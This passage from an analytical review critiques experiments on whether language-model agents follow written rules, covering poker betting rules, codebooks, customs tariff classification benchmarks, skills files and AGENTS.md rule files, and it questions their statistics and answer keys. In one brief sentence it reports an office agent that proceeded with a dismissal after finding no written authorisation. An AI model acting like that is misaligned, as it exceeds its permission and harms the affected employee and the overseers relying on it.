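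In 217 of the 218 errors, Haiku was too cautious, calling, checking or folding when the rule required a raise. Few of these decisions were close, since Haiku's stated chance of winning was on average 19 percentage points above the threshold for raising. Wang attributes the errors to hedging, in which Haiku relied on a phrase such as "marginal strength" instead of the calculation. Wang argues that the errors would have gone in both directions if Haiku simply had trouble comparing numbers.

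That argument is weaker than it looks. When a rule requires a raise, any other action is more cautious, so every error is toward caution. This rule almost always requires a raise when a player can stay in for free.

Better evidence for hedging comes from a follow-up experiment in which Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats, even when its hand looked weak. Decisions that broke the stated rule fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6 to 68.8 per cent. The instruction would probably not have helped much if Haiku were unable to compare numbers. DeepSeek-Reasoner broke its stated rule in only 3.1 per cent of readable decisions, compared with 11.3 per cent for Haiku, so the problem affects some models but perhaps not language models in general. Some of Haiku's overrides may have been sensible, because the rule ignores position and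 opponents.

Wang also compared prompts with and without a betting rule, without asking for written reasoning. With the rule added, agreement with the reference went from 53.1 to 54.6 per cent for Haiku, from 55.9 to 49.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 54.7 to 59.9 for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Wang concludes that putting the rule in the prompt does not reliably improve adherence. But the prompt allowed the model to "call or raise" whenever it had an edge, while the reference required a raise if the edge exceeded five points. A model could obey the prompt and still be marked wrong, so the comparison is poor evidence of whether the rule improves adherence.

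Conclusions are harder to reach when each depends on the one before. In RuleWeaver, the average score was 68.1 when the longest chain of reasoning had two steps, 40.0 with three and 31.2 with four.

### When a familiar meaning replaces the written one

Haiku at least restated the rule before departing from it. A model can also rely on what it already associates with a word and hardly use the definition it was given. Political scientists have studied this because they sort texts with codebooks, documents that define each category precisely. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) warned early on that a model asked to find protests may apply the general idea of a protest that it learned in training. That idea and the written definition usually give the same answer, so high accuracy does not show which one the model used.

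Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested whether models follow a label's definition or its name by attaching each definition to a different label. If the definition of a rally now appears under "march", for example, a model that follows the codebook should call a rally a march. On news reports of protests, Mistral-7B gave the label that the new codebook required in 10.75 per cent of cases and the old label in 55.8 per cent. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B, tested on a smaller sample, gave the required label in 24.5 per cent of cases and the old label in 57.0 per cent.

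Training models on human-labelled texts improved their ordinary accuracy but made them more likely to keep using the old labels. Mishra and colleagues scored Mistral from 0 to 1 on how well it followed a fully rearranged codebook. It scored about 0.02 when the labelled examples in the prompt still carried the old labels, and between 0.49 and 0.70 when they matched the new definitions. An organisation that revises a definition but leaves old examples in the prompt may therefore find that the model still applies the old definition.

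Swapping labels is an artificial test, and models do make some use of definitions. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) used a codebook in which an announced hunger strike counts as a threat, one under way as a protest, and one that has ended as yielding. Four small models scored 0.457 on average with label names alone and 0.633 with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. The models also kept most of their performance when neutral placeholders replaced the label names, so they could work from definitions when the labels had no familiar meaning.

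Reversing the order of the entries changed 21.2 per cent of the answers but barely affected overall accuracy. Scores fell to around 0.1 when the labels were swapped. He et al. caution that their swapped prompts still contained some of the old names, so some of that drop may come from contradictory instructions.

Conflicts between a written definition and a familiar one also arise naturally. "Toxic" can mean an attack on someone's identity in one dataset and any disruptive behaviour in an online game in another. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, gave nine models only the name of such a task, then added definitions, examples or automatically improved prompts. The additions corrected 34.8 per cent of the original errors. Definitions borrowed from the wrong dataset shifted the models' answers but did not lower their reported confidence, so a confidence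 score would not reveal the mismatch.

These codebook experiments used small or older models, and the leading models of late 2026 may follow unfamiliar definitions more readily. The risk matters most when a procedure gives an ordinary word a special meaning, as when the customs nomenclature counts palladium as platinum.

Sometimes the written definition is at fault. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook for politicians' claims of credit at European summits. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, coders who had trained together reached 0.78, while independent coders working from the published text reached only about 0.43. The trained coders had probably learned distinctions that nobody wrote down, and a model given only the text would lack them too. Clarifying the unclear entries in this codebook and one other reduced the targeted errors on new documents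 without any change to the model.

### Acting on the conclusion

In poker this step almost never failed. Haiku's action differed from its stated decision in 0.7 per cent of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's in 1.8 per cent and DeepSeek-Reasoner's in 1.4 per cent. When Wang instead inferred the decision from the models' free-form reasoning, a cruder method, the mismatch rose to 26 per cent for Haiku and 22 per cent for Flash-Lite. The reasoning often mentions several possible actions, and the software picked the wrong one. The same measurement problem could explain some reports of agents not doing what they say.

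But the poker models stated a decision and acted on it in the same short response. In office work, an agent can make many tool calls between deciding and acting. The agent that went ahead with a dismissal after searching for written authorisation and finding none may have concluded that it should stop and then failed to, or it may never have reached that conclusion. To find out, its developers would have to make it write down a decision before acting, as Wang did.

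## What happened when expert rules were added to agents that classify goods for customs?

Testing whether a rule helps an agent requires running the same agent with and without it, because knowing where the agent goes wrong isn't enough. Yang and colleagues did this in customs classification with six decision rules written by experts. One agent's score fell by three percentage points, another's rose by 1.65 and a third's barely changed. They concluded that current agents struggle to apply human-written rules, but the differences are too small to support that, and many entries in the answer key are disputable.

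### What HSCodeComp measures

HSCodeComp contains 632 products from a large online marketplace, covering 27 chapters of the Harmonized System. The agent must return a ten-digit code based on the seller's title, a list of attributes, the marketplace category and the price. Some agents also see the product image. Yang and colleagues left out any product that shared both its category and its code with one already in the set, so that common, easy goods wouldn't dominate. The listings are messy. For example, one pack of disposable gloves is described as nitrile, a synthetic rubber, in its title but as PVC, a plastic, in its material field.

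Two customs experts assigned a code to each product. They first searched CROSS, the public database of American customs rulings, for a similar product. They usually found none, and in those cases they worked through the tariff with the six rules. A senior expert settled disagreements, and the team discarded a product if neither code was valid. Yang and colleagues put the accuracy of human experts at 95.0 per cent but do not explain how they measured it. Their best agent, which used the open-source scaffold SmolAgent with GPT-5 and had access to the images, reached 46.83 per cent. The version they published in July 2026 has the same two figures.

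Accuracy at ten digits depends on more than the General Rules, because the last four digits are specific to the American tariff. GPT-5's scores with and without the scaffold show how much this affects accuracy.

| Digits that must be right | GPT-5 alone, with images | SmolAgent with GPT-5 and images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.12% | 82.06% |
| 4 | 70.89% | 72.06% |
| 6 | 59.97% | 62.38% |
| 8 | 41.46% | 52.38% |
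| 10 | 29.27% | 46.83% |

The scaffold, with its search tools, added 17.6 points at ten digits but only 2.4 at six and none at the chapter level. Most of the gain came from the national digits, where looking up the current schedule can help an agent a great deal. Yang and colleagues also found that agents produced far fewer outdated or non-existent codes than models without tools.

This makes the rule experiment harder to interpret, because Yang and colleagues report its scores only at the ten-digit level. If the rules improved the choice of heading but something else went wrong in the later digits, the published scores would not show the improvement.

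### What the agents were given

The six rules are a paraphrase of the General Rules of Interpretation, with examples, and the prompt includes an instruction to apply them in order "without skipping". In both conditions, the agents could search the tariff, including its headings and legal notes. The experiment therefore tested whether an extra page on how to use the tariff helps, not how agents would do without the tariff.

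GPT-5 also seems to use some of the General Rules without being given them. Yang and colleagues left the six rules out of their default set-up, but in one of their published examples the agent justifies its choice of tariff code by citing the product's "essential character", a phrase from Rule 3(b).

The paraphrase also departs from the official text in ways that could change an answer. The prompt's version no longer limits the essential character test to mixtures, composite goods and retail sets, so the main material, function or use can decide the code of any product that fits several headings. Official Rule 2(b) widens the range of headings that might cover a mixed product and leaves the choice among them to Rule 3. The prompt's version instead classifies a mixed product under its original material if the product keeps its original character.

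The example for specificity is also odd, because it places an electric toothbrush under domestic electromechanical appliances rather than toothbrushes. That code may be right, but most readers would call "toothbrush" the more specific description. An agent that followed this page exactly would sometimes depart from the customs rules, so even a clear drop in accuracy would not prove that *correct* rules do harm.

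### A loss of nineteen products

All three agents in the comparison used GPT-5.

| Scaffold | Without the six rules | With the six rules | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolAgent, with images | 46.83% | 43.83% | −3.00 |
| Aworld | 41.30% | 42.95% | +1.65 |
| WebSailor | 35.44% | 35.43% | −0.01 |

SmolAgent's loss amounts to about 19 products out of 632. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

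√[(0.4683 × 0.5317 + 0.4383 × 0.5617) / 632] ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval then runs from a loss of about 8.5 points to a gain of about 2.5. The average change across the three scaffolds is a loss of 0.45 points, and by the same method its interval runs from about −3.6 to +2.7. These figures are compatible with rules that do substantial damage to SmolAgent, and also with rules that help it a little.

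The independent-samples method doesn't quite fit here because both runs used the same products. A better test would count the products on which the agent switched between a right and a wrong answer. If the rules turned 19 right answers into wrong ones and changed nothing else, that would be strong evidence of harm. If they spoiled 60 answers and repaired 41, the net loss would be the same, but chance could more easily produce it. A net loss of 19 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if there were no more than about 94 switches in total. Yang and colleagues do not report the number of switches.

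Some switching between right and wrong answers is likely, since merely reordering the codebook changed about a fifth of the answers in the experiment by He and colleagues. The comparison is loose because those models were small and a changed answer can be wrong both times. Still, 94 switches would be only 15 per cent of the products in HSCodeComp.

Repeated runs would also help, because readers need to know how much single runs vary to judge a three-point drop. Yang and colleagues ran SmolAgent up to 16 times on each product to test whether majority voting improves accuracy. They report how the vote performed but not how much the single runs differed. Their text also names GPT-5 without a scaffold among the systems in the rule experiment, but their table has no result for it.

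Another experiment in the same paper is a further reason for caution. Adding images raised SmolAgent's score by 4.1 points with GPT-5 as the backbone, but changed it by only −0.10, +0.28 and +0.95 points with three other backbones. GPT-5 may have been better at using images. Or the resulting 46.83 per cent may have come from a slightly lucky run, in which case a second run would probably have scored lower with or without the rules. SmolAgent with images and the rules still scored a point higher than SmolAgent with neither.

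Aworld's and WebSailor's published percentages are not possible scores out of 632 products, so these agents may not have completed them all. Aworld's score is 42.95 per cent, but 271 correct answers out of 632 would be 42.88 per cent and 272 would be 43.04. Its score does match 271 out of 631. WebSailor's score is 35.43 per cent, but 224 correct answers out of 632 would round to 35.44. The difference could be a typing error, or WebSailor could have got 220 out of 621 right.

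SmolAgent's baseline has the same problem. None of its five accuracies, from two digits to ten, matches a whole number of products out of 632, but all five match a whole number out of 630. If the baseline was scored on 630 products, SmolAgent classified 295 of them correctly without the rules and 277 of 632 with them, a loss of 18 products instead of 19.

The most natural explanation is that a few runs crashed or returned nothing usable, and that Yang and colleagues sometimes left those products out of the total. One or two missing products hardly matter. But if eleven were left out for WebSailor, its apparent tie is meaningless, because a score over 621 products can't be compared with a score over 632 to a hundredth of a point.

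The experiment was too small to show whether the rules did harm. An experiment with independent samples would need roughly 4,300 products in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true three-point difference.

Even a confirmed loss would not show that the agents struggled to apply the rules. Yang and colleagues scored only the final codes, and a code could also be marked wrong because the agent misread a fact or because the answer key was mistaken.

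### The audit of the answer key

Yang and colleagues checked their answer key by having another senior expert recode a random tenth of the 632 products. The expert disagreed with 2 per cent of the codes, presumably one product out of 63. Because the sample was small, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 8.5 per cent.

The May 2026 audit by Zhang and colleagues points to a much larger problem. Of the 226 products in dispute, the customs-trained reviewer sided with the system on 96 and with the answer key on 34, judged 83 arguable, and found that faulty data had spoiled the other 13. The first verdicts came from a different language model than the one that had classified the goods, and it was told to rely only on the text of the rules.

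The 96 products alone are 15 per cent of HSCodeComp. Some of the published examples look like clear mistakes in the answer key. The key lists a complete network video recorder under a subheading for parts, and denim jeans under knitted trousers, although denim is woven. It classifies loose freshwater pearls as articles made of pearls, which would suit a finished necklace.

One check found about 2 per cent disagreement and the other found much more, possibly because the experts behind the key shared working conventions that are not in the rules. Yang and colleagues' 2026 version describes a panel of 26 experts who followed the official rules together with an "empirical knowledge base". Experts who use the same knowledge base can agree with one another and still depart from the legal text, which would make the key consistent but not necessarily correct. Nobody has tested this explanation.

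The audit has serious weaknesses besides the reviewer's early sight of the language model's verdicts. The team was judging its own product, although some members work for the Chinese customs administration in Shanghai and have relevant expertise. The team also checked only the cases where the system and the answer key disagreed. The audit could therefore raise the system's score but not lower it, because it missed any case where both gave the same wrong code.

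Zhang and colleagues published 26 sample cases and offer the rest on request. The sample contains contradictions. They list a bicycle padlock as a case where their system was wrong. Their table gives 8301.40 as the answer key's code and 8301.10 as the system's, but they explain that 8301.10 specifically names padlocks, which supports the system's answer. A wire filter basket has the same problem. Either the codes for these two cases are in the wrong columns or both cases are listed under the wrong verdict, and they are two of only five published examples of that verdict.

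The phone-screen film discussed earlier is one of the cases decided in the system's favor, even though the listing omits the fact about the adhesive that the answer depends on. A stricter reviewer would probably have called the case undecidable.

The summary figure is also wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that their system's accuracy rises from 64.2 to about 85.8 per cent if they count the 96 favourable cases and the 13 data faults as not incorrect. Their own table gives less. The system matched the key on 406 products, and

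(406 + 96 + 13) / 632 = 81.5%.

The more generous published figure, which also counts the 83 arguable cases as correct, is 96.2 per cent, but with 34 errors it cannot be higher than 94.6 per cent. Both published figures may come from an earlier count. Crediting a system for the 13 products with faulty data is generous in any case, and excluding them gives 502 correct out of 619, or 81.1 per cent.

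Zhang and colleagues call the audit preliminary and warn against treating its proportions as definitive, which seems right. The direction of the finding is more certain than its size, because anyone who compares the product with the heading can see several of the errors.

### The diabetic bracelet

Yang and colleagues use a $1.71 silicone bracelet for people with type 2 diabetes to illustrate how agents misapply rules. The agent classified it under 7117.90.7500, imitation jewellery of plastics worth more than 20 cents a dozen. The answer key gives 3926.90.9989, a residual code for plastic articles. They argue that the bracelet's form misled the agent. In their view, the medical warning makes it a medical alert device, and this essential character overrides its appearance and excludes it from the jewellery chapter.

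The agent had cited three American customs rulings, and all three exist and support it. The closest is U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Classification of a Medical ID Band/Bracelet, Item Number 407238* (2006), which concerns a silicone bracelet sold with removable bands for several conditions, one of them printed "Diabetic". (The date on the ruling must be wrong, because it answers a letter of July 2007.)

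The agency began with Rule 1, which puts the headings and legal notes first. A note to the plastics chapter excludes imitation jewellery, so the agency had to decide whether the bracelet was jewellery before it could consider plastics. The notes to the jewellery chapter list bracelets among "small objects of personal adornment". The bracelet was attractive as well as useful, and the agency classified it as imitation jewellery.

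The other two rulings supply the last digits of the code. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of silicone wristband from China* (2010) gives a wristband inscribed with words the same code the agent chose. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of silicone wristband bracelets from China* (2010) gives one code if a dozen are worth more than 20 cents and another if they are not. The agent multiplied $1.71 by twelve and got $20.52. This is a retail price, not a customs value, but it is more than 100 times the threshold.

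Further rulings that the agent did not cite also support its classification. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of two bracelets from China* (2014) gives the agent's ten-digit code to a silicone bracelet for emergency medical identification. The same agency's *Reconsideration of Headquarters Ruling Letter H186959* (2014) puts silicone bands made to be worn on the wrist in the jewellery heading under Rule 1 alone. It puts other bands, such as one for binding papers, under 3926.90.99, the first eight digits of the key's code. British practice looks similar, since *Information for ruling 600011029* (2024) puts a plain silicone wristband in the jewellery heading.

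U.S. Customs and Border Protection has answered Yang and colleagues' argument. When the agency proposed to treat certain neoprene and nylon medical alert bracelets as imitation jewellery, someone objected that they are utilitarian and not for adornment. The agency rejected the objection in *Modification of NY G82337; Classification of Certain Medical Alert Bracelets* (2016). It reasoned that because the legal note names bracelets, it did not need to "reach the question of utility".

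The strongest support for the key's answer is the ruling on the bracelet with removable bands. In that ruling, the agency accepted that bracelets designed solely for function fall outside the jewellery heading, and it observed that without its bands the product gave no obvious sign of a medical condition. A bracelet with a permanent warning has a better case for exclusion. But the listing advertises a "fashion" bracelet in a "trendy" style and gives its function as "None". Even without those details, the 2016 ruling makes the key's answer hard to defend.

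Essential character does not justify the answer key's code either. The listing gives silicone as the material and mentions no metal, so official Rule 3(b) would not apply. None of these rulings covers the exact product, but American practice supports the agent's code much more strongly. The experts should have reached that code by following their own procedure, which required them to look for a similar ruling before turning to the rules.

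In a similar case, the agent classified a pack of decorative PVC stickers as printed pictures and cited four rulings, but there is a good argument for the key's answer, self-adhesive plastic film. Under a note to the plastics section, plastic goods belong in the chapter on printed matter if their printing is more than incidental, but self-adhesive film is exempt. The agent applied the test of incidental printing to goods that the note exempts. However, the key's subheading is for rolls, and the listing is for packs of 10, 30 or 60 pieces, so the key may have the right heading but the wrong code.

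### How a faulty key could penalise obedience

Random errors in an answer key mostly make a real difference between the two conditions look smaller than it is, because agents lose points on the affected products with or without the rules. Errors that tend to mark rule-following answers wrong are worse, because they can make an improvement look like a loss.

Zhang and colleagues published 13 examples in which the reviewer sided with their system, and these show signs of such a lean. In five of them, the stated reason is that the key uses a residual heading or subheading although a specific one exists. The five products are the phone film, a GPS dog collar, a skin-treatment laser, a neck gaiter and a pair of running shoes. An agent that followed the instruction to prefer the more specific description would tend to disagree with the key on products like these.

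Changed answers on just 19 products could account for SmolAgent's entire reported loss of three points. Suppose that without the six rules it matched the key on 19 of the 96 products where the reviewer found the key's code less well supported. If the rules moved it to the better-supported code on all 19, its score would fall by three points even though its classifications had improved.

This could have happened, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Yang and colleagues published no product-by-product results for the rule experiment, and the 96 products come from disagreements with a different system. Aworld used the same backbone, rules and key and scored higher with the rules, which counts against a strong effect of this kind.

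The bracelet example can't supply the missing evidence, because it came from the default set-up, which didn't include the six rules. The rules might even have moved the agent *towards* classifying the bracelet as a key. Rule 1 in the prompt favours jewellery, as the official rule does, but the prompt's looser version of essential character makes it easier to argue from function, as Yang and colleagues do.

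## Do written rules help or hurt agents in other kinds of work?

Researchers have also run larger experiments outside customs that compare how agents perform the same task with and without written guidance. Most involve programming. Expert instructions for specialised tasks raised success rates by about 17 percentage points on average, but general programming rules made little measurable difference. Some of the reported drops in performance are probably real, but the experiments are too small to show which ones.

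### Skills for specialised tasks

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from SOPBench's) tested agents on 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance and office work. Each task came with one or more skills, which had to cover a whole class of problems without giving away the answer to the task. The team paired models with scaffolds to make 18 configurations, and each configuration attempted each task three times with the skills and three times without. A program marked every attempt as a pass or a fail.

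The average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and all 18 configurations improved. The gains ranged from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1. They also varied by scaffold, with Claude Opus 4.7 gaining 18.2 points in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but only 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold.

Li and colleagues discarded candidate tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. That is sensible for a test meant to compare skills, but it means the average is probably too high as a forecast for ordinary work.

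Focused skills seemed to work better than exhaustive ones. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and tasks with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. Skills of compact or standard length added about 20 points, while the most comprehensive ones added 0.7. However, the comparison by number of skills is between different tasks, and the comparison by length seems to be too. A broad subject might have long documentation and also be hard to help with. Giving agents either a short or a long skill for the same task would show whether length itself makes the difference.

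When agents had to write their own skills first, their pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills in the three configurations that Li and colleagues tested this way. Agents confidently wrote some skills that were wrong, but bad instructions don't fully explain the loss. In other attempts, the agent never opened what it had written, or used effort on writing that it needed for the task.

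### Are the losses real?

Thirteen of the 87 tasks had a lower pass rate with skills than without. The largest drop, on two tasks, was 7.4 percentage points, a difference of four attempts out of 54 per task in each condition.

Li and colleagues compared the records of these attempts and blamed skills that prescribe one correct but cumbersome method. For one of the two tasks, scheduling exams, the skill describes an optimisation model that would need about 245,000 yes-or-no variables, while the reference solution uses a much lighter search. This explanation is plausible, but agents ran out of time about equally often with the skill (25 of 46 attempts) and without it (23 of 46).

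Those counts come from *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026), which reanalyzes 8,769 published SkillsBench attempts. Its data cover 83 tasks and 28 configurations, so the totals differ slightly from the original ones. Zhang and Long divided the attempts into 1,531 cells. Each cell contains one configuration's attempts at one task, with at most three per condition.

The test for each task shuffled the labels "with skill" and "without skill" within every cell 100,000 times. If a skill does nothing, the labels are arbitrary, and shuffling them should often give a difference as large as the real one. Skills produced significant gains on 30 tasks and significant losses on none, after a correction that allows about a tenth of the significant results to be false.

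This test could easily miss a harmful skill. Zhang and Long estimate that, with three attempts per condition, it can reliably detect a loss on a task only if the true loss exceeds about 24 points, even with 18 configurations and no correction for testing many tasks. Ten attempts would lower the threshold to about 13 points.

The starting score also limits the change that can be measured in a cell. In 921 of the 1,531 cells, the agent failed every attempt without the skill, so its score could not fall. The 206 cells with an apparent loss are therefore 13 per cent of all cells but 34 per cent of the 610 in which a loss was possible. In 210 cells, the agent always succeeded without the skill, so its score could not rise, and one failure in three attempts with the skill looks like a 33-point loss.

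Many apparent losses come from luck, as a simple case shows. Suppose an agent succeeds 70 per cent of the time whether or not it has a certain skill, and makes three attempts each way. The chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes are 0.027, 0.189, 0.441 and 0.343. The two conditions tie with a probability equal to the sum of the squares of these numbers, about 0.35. Otherwise each condition is equally likely to come out ahead, so the probability of an apparent loss is

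(1 − 0.35) / 2 ≈ 0.33.

A skill with no effect would look harmful in a third of such cells. If someone reran only those cells, the average loss would disappear, because the bad luck that got them picked would not repeat. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of results selected for being extreme to be closer to the average when measured again.

Zhang and Long checked for it by holding back one attempt per condition in each cell and using the rest to select the cells with an apparent loss. The selected cells showed an average loss of 55.6 points in the attempts used to select them, but only 6.9 points in the held-back attempts (95 per cent interval 0.7 to 12.9).

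The remaining 6.9 points are the best evidence in SkillsBench that skills sometimes do harm. But they are an average over many cells and do not show that any particular skill is harmful. The loss could also have another cause, such as a server fault that spoiled several attempts in the same condition.

This affects decisions about which skills to keep. An organisation might reasonably drop a skill when the agent already does well without it, but the apparent gain from doing so in the recorded data was mostly due to chance. Leaving out skills wherever the no-skill score was at least 80 per cent seemed to add 2.65 points. The same rule seemed to add 3.5 points after Zhang and Long shuffled the labels, which removes any real effect of the skills, and it added only 0.02 points on held-back attempts.

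Some of the largest gains are questionable as well. In one task the agent had to find the distance from an earthquake to a plate boundary, and the grader accepted only answers within ten metres of the reference value. The skill named the map projection used to calculate that value, but the task description did not. For the same earthquake, three reasonable methods give about 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 kilometres, and only the second passes. Zhang and Long found three tasks of this kind, with an average gain of 68 points. Without these tasks, the average gain in their data falls from 17.6 to 15.3 points.

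The skill partly supplied the marking scheme, which is a flaw in a test of general expertise. In an organisation, telling people what is expected may be the purpose of a written procedure. A company that always uses one map projection has to tell its staff which one, because they couldn't work it out from their knowledge of geography.

### Ready-made skills for programmers

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, tested 98 public programming skills. They used a language model to write ten requirements for each skill, then ran four configurations on each requirement, once with the skill and once without. The design favours the skills, since every requirement tests something the skill claims to cover. Yet across 3,920 pairs of runs, the average share of checks passed rose only from 76.6 per cent without the skill to 76.9 per cent with it.

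Of the 98 skills, four helped significantly, two did significant harm and 92 had no detectable effect. At the 5 per cent threshold, chance alone could produce about five significant results among 98 skills that do nothing, so some of the six may be chance results. Two are less likely to be, because their effects were large and had the same direction in all four configurations. A skill for the configuration library Viper added 17.7 points, and one for asynchronous programming in Python took away 17.0.

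The Viper skill worked by supplying a step that agents often left out. All 40 runs with the skill used the library, compared with only 20 without it. The other agents tended to write their own configuration loaders, which passed the agents' own tests but failed the official checks. It is less clear how much this would help on other work, because solutions here were expected to use that library.

The clearest example of harm is a skill with templates for automated workflows on GitHub. The task required four new files in the folder `ci/`. Without the skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 put them there and passed all 16 checks. With the skill, it copied a closely matching template, including its folder, and failed 14 of the 16 checks. Two other requirements failed in the same way. Across the test, Han and colleagues counted 118 pairs in which the skill lowered the score by at least 50 points, and in 39 of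 them the grader could not find the agent's work where it should have been.

Several differences could explain why SkillsBench found a gain of 16.6 points and this test found a gain of 0.3. The agents in this test already passed more than three quarters of the checks without skills, and public skills for popular tools mostly repeat what a model has seen in training. SkillsBench used skills supplied by experts for difficult tasks, and removed tasks where the skills made no difference. Even with these choices, software engineering had one of the smallest gains in SkillsBench, at 11.6 points.

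### Do prohibitions work better than advice?

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the customs researchers, tested programmers' rule files with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, with hidden tests that check the agent's repair. The team kept 58 tasks that the agent had solved once or twice in three attempts without rules, since rules can hardly change the result of tasks it always or never solves.

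Zhang and colleagues' most quoted finding is that randomly chosen rule files worked as well as carefully selected ones. Agents scored 63.8 per cent with either kind and 50.0 per cent without rules. They also scored higher than they did without rules when the files were for the wrong programming language or had their sentences in random order. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the presence of rules matters more than their content, perhaps because any on-topic instructions prompt the model to work more carefully.

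The conclusion depends heavily on the agent's score of 50.0 per cent without rules. In the team's next experiment, the same agent scored 60.3 per cent on the same 58 tasks, again without rules.

| Rule file | Pass rate | Against 50.0% | Against 60.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.8% | +13.8 | +3.5 |
| Curated | 63.8% | +13.8 | +3.5 |
| Popular | 60.3% | +10.3 | 0.0 |
| Wrong field | 58.6% | +8.6 | −1.7 |
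| Right field | 56.9% | +6.9 | −3.4 |
| Shuffled sentences | 56.9% | +6.9 | −3.4 |
| Original format | 56.9% | +6.9 | −3.4 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the higher figure as an average of three runs, but they report a total of 1,102 runs for that experiment, which is only enough for one run of the 58 tasks without rules. If there was only one, the agent solved 29 tasks the first time and 35 the second, which is an ordinary amount of variation. Pooling the two gives a baseline of about 55 per cent and gains of roughly 2 to 9 points.

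None of the seven rule files scored significantly higher than the first baseline, a single run without rules. The team relies instead on all seven having scored higher, which would happen by chance less than once in a hundred times if the comparisons were independent. They aren't, because all seven use the same baseline run, and an unusually low score on that run would make every rule file look better. In a later experiment on 35 tasks, the agent scored between 68.6 and 74.3 per cent without rules and 65.7 per cent with 18 curated rules, so the rules appeared to do slight harm there.

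The paper's title comes from an ablation of those 18 rules. The team removed one rule at a time and counted it as helpful if the score fell by more than five points, or harmful if it rose by more than five. With 35 tasks, a net change of two tasks is enough to cross either threshold. The three rules that counted as helpful were all prohibitions, such as not refactoring unrelated code, while the four that counted as harmful were all positive instructions, such as following the existing code style. The other eleven rules, including two prohibitions, fell in between.

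Only the refactoring rule had a significant effect, a 20-point drop when it was missing, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it would not survive a correction for testing 18 rules. The pattern also disappears if the threshold is ten points instead of five. Two of their other results point the other way:

- When the team added rules singly to 17 tasks that the agent normally solved, the ban on installing new dependencies was among the three most damaging, although the ablation had classed it as helpful.
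- In a comparison of whole sets of rules, prohibitions scored 60.3 per cent and instructions about tools and process scored 63.8.

A ban on refactoring may well help in SWE-bench, where the agent has to make a narrow repair without breaking anything else. But the evidence does not support a general preference for prohibitions, and such a preference would make little sense for business procedures, because most of their steps are required actions.

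The experiment also left out the rules most likely to matter. Zhang and colleagues collected 25,532 rules from public files and classed 65 per cent of them as specific to one project, such as where to find an access key. They tested only rules that could apply to any project. A capable model already knows most of that advice, so it would not be surprising if rules chosen at random worked as well as rules chosen carefully.

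### Three studies of AGENTS.md

Three other studies used the rule files that real projects keep for their agents. Their findings on cost differ, and none shows a clear effect on correctness.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects. Instruction files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.21). Files written by a language model lowered it by 2 points on these tasks and by 0.5 points on 300 tasks from SWE-bench. These drops could also be chance. The model-written files increased the cost of a task by 20 to 23 per cent, and the developers' files increased it by about 19 per cent on average.

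The agents followed the instructions in the files. They used uv, a package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. This extra work cost money but rarely turned a failure into a success. Project overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, recreate 124 small changes from ten projects. With an AGENTS.md file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and the median output fell by 16.6 per cent. They looked through 50 of the changes for obvious failures but did not otherwise test whether the changes were correct, so the agent may have saved some of that time by checking its work less.

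Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tried to reconcile these results with 288 graded runs on up to 17 tasks. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 53.3 per cent of attempts without a context file and 55.6 per cent with one. Codex, running GPT-5.5, went from 58.8 to 56.9 per cent. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. It would miss even a 30-point effect almost half the time, according to Khatri's simulation.

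Khatri suggests that the earlier studies disagreed because a task that is borderline for one agent can be trivial or hopeless for another. Such differences did appear in the results, but they do not explain the disagreement about cost. One of the four agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested was Codex with GPT-5.2, a close relative of the model that Lulla and colleagues used, and its costs rose too. Gloaguen and colleagues also measured money and steps, while Lulla and colleagues measured time and output. The tasks differed in size as well. Lulla and colleagues accepted only changes of up to 100 lines, whereas the average change in the other study was 119 lines. On a small job, reading a short description of the project may take less work than the searching it saves, but neither team tested this.

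A rule file can save an agent time. In an example from Khatri, the file for a compiler project includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and its average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. The comparison covers only five tasks, and Codex did not show a similar saving.

The same study suggests why the files rarely affect correctness. Khatri examined failures that came within a few tests of passing and found mistakes that nothing in a typical rule file would have prevented, such as a bug in an otherwise complete optimisation.

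### Taking a company's policy away

In customer service, an agent can hardly do the job without the company's policy. τ-bench (2024) tested this by removing the policy from the prompt. GPT-4o's performance fell much more on the airline tasks than on the shop tasks. A sensible person could guess many of a shop's rules, but not this airline's rule against changing its cheapest tickets.

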